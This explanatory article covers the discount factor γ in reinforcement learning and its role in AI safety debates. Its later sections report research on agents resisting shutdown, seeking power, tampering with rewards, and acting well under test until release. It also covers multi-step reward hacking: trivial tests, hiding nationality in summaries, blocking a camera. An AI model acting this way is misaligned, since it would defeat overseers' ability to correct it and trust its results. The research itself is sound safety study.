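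Here ∇ln π(A_t|S_t) is the direction that makes the chosen action more likely, and Q_γ is the expected discounted return from taking it. Discounting appears twice, inside Q_γ and in the factor γ^t, which reduces the influence of later steps. Common implementations leave out γ^t. If they included it, at γ = 0.99, a decision 1,000 steps into an episode would have about 0.00004 times the weight of the first, and the agent would learn almost nothing from that decision.

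The shortened update does not follow the gradient of the undiscounted return either, because Q_γ still discounts later rewards. Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, proved that it need not be the gradient of any function. In their example, the agent continues from one state to a second with probability p₁, where it has probability p₂ of choosing an action with a reward of +1. A separate parameter controls each probability. The discounted objective is γp₁p₂ and the undiscounted one is p₁p₂. The shortened update changes the first parameter according to the discounted objective and the second according to the undiscounted one.

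Differentiating a smooth function by its first and second parameters gives the same result in either order. For this update, the two results differ by a factor of γ, so the update is not the gradient of any smooth function unless γ = 1.

Nota and Thomas also constructed a case in which the update leads to the worst possible policy. One parameter sets the probability of choosing action a over action b in every state, and γ = 0. Always choosing a gives rewards of 1, −2 and 100, while always choosing b gives −1, 2 and −100, so a is better for both the first reward and the total. But the shortened update gives the second decision full weight and counts only its immediate reward. Action b is ahead by 4 on that reward, which outweighs a's lead of 2 at the first decision, so the agent learns to choose b. Nota and Thomas add that similar examples exist for discount factors of 0.99 and above if the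 episodes are long enough.

Nota and Thomas reviewed all eight policy-gradient algorithms in a popular code library and found that every one omitted γ^t, but only one of the eight accompanying papers pointed this out. An October 2026 revision stresses that the proof covers the basic update and not the complete algorithms, which add other modifications. These algorithms work well in many applications, and Nota and Thomas say the precise reason remains an open question. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) treats the update without γ^t as a biased approximation to the gradient of the undiscounted return. This fits how most designers use γ, since they usually care about the undiscounted total.

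### Why language models usually have γ = 1

Developers use reinforcement learning to improve language models that have already learned to predict text. In the usual formulation, each action adds one token (a word or part of a word), and the state is the prompt plus everything written so far. The episode ends when the model finishes its response or reaches a length limit. A program may then check the answer and give a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise.

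When a language model is trained with reinforcement learning, the total reward is finite, so discounting is not needed to keep it bounded. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all training frameworks set γ = 1 and that developers rarely explore other values. With a single reward R at the end of a response of T tokens, the return from the first token is γ^{T−1}R. If γ = 0.999 and R = 1 for a correct answer, the return is 0.91 for a correct answer of 100 tokens and 0.37 for one of 1,000 tokens. Lowering γ therefore penalizes length. To get shorter responses, developers more often impose a limit or subtract an explicit penalty from the reward.

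The choice of algorithm can also determine γ. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method, samples several responses to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. When developers apply it to tasks with many turns, such as repeated use of a search engine, they often treat the whole interaction as one action. *GEM* (Liu, Sims and colleagues, 2025) notes that this effectively sets γ to 1 and removes any incentive to finish sooner.

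### Shorter answers at the same accuracy

Long responses cost money and time, so a penalty on length can be useful if accuracy does not suffer. Ayoub and colleagues, in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, showed when this is possible. Let p be the probability that a policy answers correctly and L the average length of its correct responses. For γ close to 1, its discounted return is approximately:

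p × [1 − (1−γ)(L−1)]

As γ approaches 1, the length term becomes too small to outweigh any difference in accuracy p, but it still separates policies with the same p. Every Blackwell-optimal policy therefore has the highest achievable accuracy and, among policies with that accuracy, the shortest correct responses.

The required γ can be very close to 1. Suppose one policy is correct 90% of the time with 101-token responses, and another is correct 89% of the time with 51-token responses. Their discounted returns are 0.90γ¹⁰⁰ and 0.89γ⁵⁰, so the more accurate policy has the higher return only when γ is above about 0.9998.

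Ayoub and colleagues lowered γ as far as they could without reducing accuracy on the training problems, instead of trying to calculate this threshold for real models. They discounted only the reward for a correct answer, and based the discount only on the number of tokens in the model's reasoning. When they discounted the whole response, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. The model sometimes left out required formatting tags or dropped zeros from long numbers.

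They trained each model with GRPO, with and without discounting, and averaged the results below over three training runs:

| Model and test | Tokens, γ = 1 | Tokens, γ < 1 | Accuracy, γ = 1 | Accuracy, γ < 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 218 | 170 | 91.1% | 91.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 125 | 109 | 80.9% | 81.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 491 | 385 | 64.8% | 64.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 328 | 258 | 24.5% | 24.8% |

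For each model and dataset, Ayoub and colleagues reported the discounted setting with the shortest responses among those that matched the undiscounted model's training accuracy. The table therefore shows that at least one γ below 1 preserved training accuracy in each case. In a separate test on a smaller model, lower values of γ kept shortening the responses but could reduce accuracy.

Discounting can also lead an agent to learn a more efficient method. Liu and colleagues trained a small language model to guess a hidden number between 1 and 50, telling it after each wrong guess whether the number was higher or lower. Binary search, which halves the remaining range each time, needs at most six guesses. Agents trained with smaller discount factors took fewer turns and approached this optimum. In one example at γ = 0.9, the agent guessed 25, 12, 18, 21 and 23 before reaching 22. At γ = 0.999,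 an agent used all 10 of its guesses and repeated at least one.

Liu and colleagues attribute the failure at γ = 0.999 to the lack of an incentive to finish early, but that can't be the whole explanation. An agent that runs out of guesses also misses the reward for a correct answer, so binary search would have been better even without discounting. The lower γ probably made the better strategy easier to learn as well as more valuable.

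### When discounting removes necessary steps

In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that discounting greatly reduced performance on longer tasks. They trained language-model agents in AppWorld, a simulated set of applications where a task might be to move a wake-up alarm and disable all the others. After each turn, their method reruns the tests that define success and rewards the agent for any increase in the fraction passed. The agent also receives a reward of 1 for completing the task. The method sets how strongly to reinforce each turn by combining a score for the whole attempt with the return from that turn onwards. Discounting affects only the return.

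Changing γ from 0.95 to 1 raised the completion rate on 168 test tasks from 68.5% to 71.5% for a 4-billion-parameter model, from 68.2% to 78.2% for a 9-billion-parameter model, and from 65.1% to 78.7% for a 35-billion-parameter model. Each figure is the average of three training runs. The smallest gain is close to the variation between runs, but the other two are too large for that variation to easily explain. A different algorithm, GiGPO, also improved without discounting at the two larger sizes, by about 6 and 17 points.

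Ma and colleagues call the cause a "length tax". At γ = 0.95, an extra turn reduces the credit that earlier turns receive for later rewards by 5%, even if the task requires that turn. They examined groups of training attempts in which every attempt had succeeded. The shortest attempt received the highest average credit in 92% to 94% of these groups. When they recalculated the credit with γ = 1, the figure was between 5% and 16%. The agents learned to take fewer turns, with these results for the 9-billion-parameter model:

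| Task difficulty | Turns, γ = 1 | Turns, γ = 0.95 | Success, γ = 1 | Success, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 16.4 | 14.0 | 95.2% | 88.6% |
| Medium | 21.5 | 18.0 | 78.7% | 64.8% |
| Hard | 31.2 | 24.1 | 19.4% | 9.8% |

Success fell most on medium and hard tasks, although at this model size it also fell on easy tasks. For the smallest model, success on easy tasks fell by less than 1 point.

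These results are compatible with those of Ayoub and colleagues, whose theorem guarantees the highest accuracy only when γ is close enough to 1. Ayoub and colleagues searched for a value that preserved training accuracy, whereas Ma and colleagues tested 0.95 because it was GiGPO's default. At 0.95 per turn, the first of 30 turns receives only 0.23 of the final reward. An even lower γ could work in the guessing game because the game was so short. At 0.9, the first of six guesses still receives 0.59 of the final reward. The game's shortest strategy is also its most reliable one, while an AppWorld agent that skips a step may fail the task.

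The averages in the table also suggest that a single policy was a poor compromise across tasks. Multiplying each success rate by 0.95 once for every turn after the first gives a rough discounted value. By this measure, the agent trained at 0.95 did slightly better on easy tasks (0.45 against 0.43), about equally well on medium ones, and worse on hard ones (0.03 against 0.04). The calculation ignores rewards for partial progress and uses turn counts that include failed attempts. Still, these results are what one would expect if the model learned a general habit of finishing early that helped on easy tasks and carried over to hard ones.

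Ma and colleagues compared only discount factors of 0.95 and 1, so a value in between might shorten the attempts without lowering the success rate. At 0.99, for instance, the first of 30 turns would be credited with about 75% of the final reward.

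## Discounting and the debate over agents' long-term goals, 2019 to 2026

The AppWorld agents that Ma and colleagues trained at γ = 0.95 seem to have learned a general habit of finishing early. Some AI safety researchers have considered using this kind of effect on purpose. They worry that a capable system with long-term goals would have reasons to gain power and avoid shutdown, which a system concerned only with the near future might lack. Researchers use "horizon" for several different things, which makes it hard to discuss clearly whether a low γ would produce a system concerned only with the near future.

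### Four meanings of "horizon"

The table applies four of these meanings to a language model that learns to answer mathematics questions with γ = 1.

| Horizon | What it measures | For this model |
|---|---|---|
| Effective horizon | How far ahead rewards still count in the training objective | Unlimited within an episode |
| Episode length | How long one training run lasts before it ends | One response |
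| Goal span | How far ahead the outcomes lie that the trained system tries to bring about | Unknown |
| Task length | How long a person would need for the tasks the system can complete | Possibly hours |

With γ = 1, every reward in the episode has full weight, but rewards in the next episode have none. A chess agent trained this way may plan dozens of moves ahead, but it gains nothing in training by losing one game to win the next.

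The research organisation METR times human experts on a set of tasks, fits a curve to an AI system's success rate against those times, and reports the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. *Long-Horizon Autonomy*, an online survey of work on language-model agents, gives about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 and about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. By late 2026, the strongest models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. These are human working times, and the model may need far less. They also don't show that the model gives any weight to outcomes five hours away, since it might complete a long task by taking one sensible step after another.

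### Which power-seeking results depend on γ

The best-known formal argument about farsighted agents comes from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. To measure it in a state s, they draw reward functions R at random and average how well the best policy for each would do from there:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1−γ)/γ) × E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

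Here V*_R(s, γ) is the value of the best policy, including the reward for being in s now. The agent cannot change that reward, so the formula subtracts it. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that can never leave its state, as after a shutdown, has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. If it can either stay or move permanently to a second state, its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. Neither figure depends on γ. But if the agent has to return after every visit to the second state, its power is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1+γ), which falls from 2/3 near γ = 0 to 7/12 near γ = 1 because a higher γ gives more weight to the steps it must spend back in the first state.

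Turner and colleagues then consider how often gaining power is optimal. They take a reward function, shuffle its rewards among the states in every possible way, and count how many of the shuffled versions make each action optimal. An action "tends" to be optimal if it is optimal under at least as many versions as the alternative, whatever reward function they start from.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves that, for every γ from 0 to 1, states with more options tend to have more power and actions that keep more options open tend to be optimal. Both results require a strict symmetry, in which the larger set of options contains an exact copy of the smaller one.

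The results about shutdown apply to more environments, but they assume that the agent maximises average reward, which Turner and colleagues treat as the case γ = 1. Suppose an agent can shut down at once, or walk to a junction and then settle permanently in one of two rooms, and every state has a different reward. If those rewards are shuffled among the states in every possible way, an agent that maximises average reward chooses shutdown in a third of the arrangements, since shutdown is one of three permanent outcomes. An agent with γ = 0 compares shutdown only with the junction, so it chooses shutdown in half of them. With a thousand rooms, the first fraction falls to 1 in 1,001 and the second is still a half.

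Less is known about values of γ just below 1. Power changes continuously with γ, so an action that strictly increases power at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues leave open how the results on which actions are optimal extend to these values, and only conjecture that agents with γ near 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

A low γ may also change the kind of power an agent seeks without stopping it from seeking power. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner suggests that greedier policies might gather short-term power, while Blackwell-optimal policies might gather long-term power.

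These results apply to optimal policies, which real agents rarely reach in complex environments. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends them to any decision procedure that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes. A harder problem is that the results count all shuffled versions of a reward function equally, whereas designers choose rewards for a purpose. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that it may be hard to specify a reward that does not encourage harmful power-seeking.

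### What a patient agent would pay to avoid shutdown

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) models an agent that has already finished training, which avoids the question of how designers choose rewards. The problem is to design a useful agent that shuts down when someone presses a button and does not try to prevent or cause the press. Thornley proves that, under certain conditions, more patient agents will give up more now to influence whether a later shutdown happens.

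In Thornley's example, an agent's goal is to discover facts. A useful agent should be patient enough to prefer discovering 101 facts on the second step to discovering 50 on the first. In one scenario, someone will press the shutdown button after the first step unless the agent spends that step preventing it. The agent can either discover 50 facts and shut down, or discover none on the first step and 101 on the second. Because it prefers the 101 facts, it prevents the shutdown.

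With a constant discount factor, the agent makes this choice whenever 101γ is greater than 50, so γ = 0.5 is enough. An agent that expects a reward of 1 on every future step would give up as much as γ/(1−γ) now to avoid a permanent shutdown before the next step. This amount rises quickly with γ, from 9 at γ = 0.9 to 99 at γ = 0.99 and 999 at γ = 0.999.

The theorem also covers agents that would rather shut down, which will give something up to have the button pressed. It assumes, among other conditions, that the agent's preferences are transitive and complete. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent.

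Thornley describes training impatient agents with a time-discounted reward as a promising idea. But an agent with no patience at all would consider only the result of its next action, and Thornley expects such agents to appear to be "flailing wildly". Making the agent more useful than that also makes it willing to give up more to interfere with the shutdown button. Impatience is therefore a solution only if people can ensure that interfering requires the agent to give up more than it is willing to.

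Another approach is to make the agent dislike interfering with the button. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) notes that some natural responses to Thornley do this by rejecting the assumption that the agent cares only about the results of interfering, not the act itself. Thornley doubts that training can make such an aversion reliable. An agent that learns not to block access to the button may still talk people out of pressing it, and a patient agent will give up a lot to find a method that its training did not cover.

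Thornley's own proposal, in a separate essay also called *The Shutdown Problem*, is to give up completeness. The agent would have no preference between futures of different lengths, so it would have no reason to give anything up for a longer one. Unlike an agent with a low γ, it could still be patient when comparing futures of the same length.

### A proposed ban on long-term planning agents

Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, propose that governments prohibit developers from building sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents", strictly control the resources needed to build them, and require reporting. Their definition covers any algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer those it expects to better serve a given goal over a long time horizon. Reinforcement learning agents with long horizons are the main current example.

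Cohen explained the reasoning in a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy. A sufficiently capable agent that maximises reward could take control of the system that delivers the reward and set it to the maximum. From then on, its main incentive would be to reduce the chance that anyone interrupts it. That chance never reaches zero, so the agent would always have a use for more resources. Safety tests might not reveal the danger, because an agent that recognises a test has a reason to behave well until it is released.

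The argument depends on the agent counting rewards far into the future. Cohen has designed an agent that counts only reward from the current episode. It works with a person in a sealed room, and the episode ends before the door opens. The agent may understand how its actions would affect the outside world, but those effects come too late to change its reward. The design restricts the episode and needs no discounting within it. Cohen concedes that the agent would be inconvenient for work that requires frequent contact with the outside economy.

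A regulator would also need to decide which horizon to measure. *Position* (2025) proposes regulating agents by their sequences of autonomous actions, which are easier to observe than the span of an agent's goals.

### How selection can defeat γ = 0

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, found that even setting γ = 0 does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour. In their test, an agent repeatedly plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action:

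| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1, so a discounting agent should cooperate if γ is above 0.5 and defect if it is below. An agent averages 0 per step if it always cooperates and −0.5 if it always defects.

Agents that learned with a simple policy-gradient method at γ = 0 almost always defected, as intended. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Each agent still learned with γ = 0, but in large populations many cooperated. The outer loop kept copying cooperators because it ranked agents by their latest reward, which was higher for those that had cooperated on the previous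 step.

Even without an outer loop, the Q-learning agent with γ = 0 kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. An agent that usually repeats its previous action mostly receives 0 for cooperating and −0.5 for defecting. It can therefore overestimate the value of cooperating, although defecting always gives a higher reward on the current step.

Krueger and colleagues reduced the problem by moving agents between copies of the environment, so that the benefit of cooperating went to a different agent. This brought cooperation close to its original level in most settings, but the method did not work well in a simulated news recommender. In that simulation, population-based training improved the system's predictions of what users would click and sped up changes in the users' interests and the mix of users.

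These policies were extremely simple, and the experiment gave no evidence that the agents planned ahead. The experiment does show that the γ in an algorithm describes only part of the selection that shapes an agent. A developer who trains several versions of a system and keeps the one with the best results over a month also selects for behaviour that improves results over that period.

### Replacing the agent's foresight with an overseer's

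A short-sighted agent is of little use unless something else guides it towards distant goals. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, get this guidance from an overseer. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. At each step, training favours the action a that maximises

r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a)

Here r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. Mathematically this is ordinary reinforcement learning with γ = 0 and an extra reward. An ordinary long-horizon agent learns to repeat an early action if it led to high rewards later, even if nobody understands why, whereas a MONA agent learns to repeat it only if it brought an immediate reward or the overseer expected it to help.

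The aim is to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent takes several steps that together earn a high reward in a way the designer did not want. Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both:

- In a coding task, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It received rewards for correct tests and for passing them. The ordinary agent learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy. It earned more reward than the MONA agent, but its programs did worse on a separate set of thorough tests.
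- In a loan task, a model summarised an application without mentioning nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. The data made nationality a perfect guide to the right answer. The ordinary agent learned to hide it in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA agent did about as well as is possible without knowing the nationality.
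- In a grid world, an agent had to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it saw this happen. Agents with a long enough horizon learned to block the camera with one box and then push both in. The MONA agent did not.

The method failed when approval depended on actual results. In one version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decision a fixed copy of the model made from each summary. The agent soon learned to hide the nationality again.

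MONA also limits what an agent can learn. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37" against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which top players first thought was a blunder. An overseer would probably not have approved the move, so a MONA agent would have had difficulty learning it. They think this limitation outweighs the benefit for current systems and propose the method for much more capable ones. MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that need only one step, such as writing a program that contains the expected answers to its tests. Developers therefore have to keep each step small enough to evaluate.

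Farquhar and colleagues also describe a compromise that counts rewards only for a fixed number of steps. Rewards after the cutoff have no direct influence, although the steps before it can still interact in ways that are hard to predict. Lowering γ would be less strict, since a large enough reward could still make a long hack worthwhile.

### Does γ determine what a trained agent wants?

All of these remedies change the training objective, but a trained system may not have that objective as its goal. Turner made this point in a 2022 essay, *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. An agent rewarded for solving mazes might end up wanting to reach exits or to explore, or it might have nothing that resembles a goal. The discount factor affects how strongly each action is reinforced, but the agent need not represent it.

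Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* examines models whose goals extend beyond the episode. Training gives a model no direct reason to have such goals, but does not necessarily prevent them. It will discourage a model from giving up reward now for something later. But a model that understands its situation might score well now to keep its goals intact and pursue them after release. It would then earn the same rewards as a model whose only goal is to score well, and changing γ would not separate the two. Carlsmith also distinguishes the episode a designer has in mind from the period over which training puts pressure on a model. In the experiments by Krueger and colleagues, that period was longer than the intended episode.

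Cohen replies that reinforcement learning algorithms exist to produce agents that maximise reward, so the more capable an agent is, the better its incentives should predict its behaviour. He applies this mainly to future systems. In the same interview, he described current language models as weak reinforcement learners that get most of their ability from imitating human text. If so, γ probably has even less influence on their goals than on the goals of an agent trained from scratch.

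Farquhar and colleagues accept part of the objection. They say MONA removes the incentive that reinforcement learning creates for multi-step hacks, but does not guarantee that a model will avoid them. For example, if developers give a model a "character", the model may pursue hacks because of that character, even if its training never rewarded them.

Long-term goals might also come from greater ability. *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* argues that an AI must pursue some targets robustly to do well on long tasks, because it has to keep finding ways around obstacles. These targets may differ from the ones its developers trained it on. On this view, AIs' ability to complete longer tasks is evidence that their goals are becoming more persistent, whatever the value of γ. MONA suggests a partial exception, since an overseer can supply the long-term direction.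 However, both of its language-model experiments had only two steps, so it is untested on long tasks with such models.

### Measuring language models' time preferences

To measure how language models value the future, Mazeika and colleagues asked them in *Utility Engineering* (2025) to choose between $1,000 now and a different sum, from $500 to $30,000, after a delay of 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the sum that a model valued as much as $1,000 now. If that sum was $2,000, for instance, the model gave money at that delay half the weight of money now.

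GPT-4o's discount weights closely followed a hyperbolic curve rather than the exponential one that a constant γ produces. Among the models tested, hyperbolic curves fitted larger ones better, while exponential curves fitted them worse. Mazeika and colleagues left out models whose answers were too inconsistent to give a curve.

They conclude that larger models place considerable weight on the future, but the shape of a discount curve cannot establish this, because its steepness matters as much. After n months, a hyperbolic weight of 1/(1 + 0.1n) leaves 14% at five years, while an exponential weight of 0.99ⁿ leaves 55%. People also tend to discount hyperbolically, so the models may have learned the pattern from human writing about money. A choice between hypothetical payments does not show that a model would act now to bring about something in five years.

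The same study looked for signs of the goals that worry Thornley and Cohen. Larger models were more strongly opposed to gaining power by coercion, while their moderate preference for other kinds of power did not change with scale. Larger models were also less willing to accept future changes to their values, though Mazeika and colleagues note that this does not mean current models actively resist such changes.
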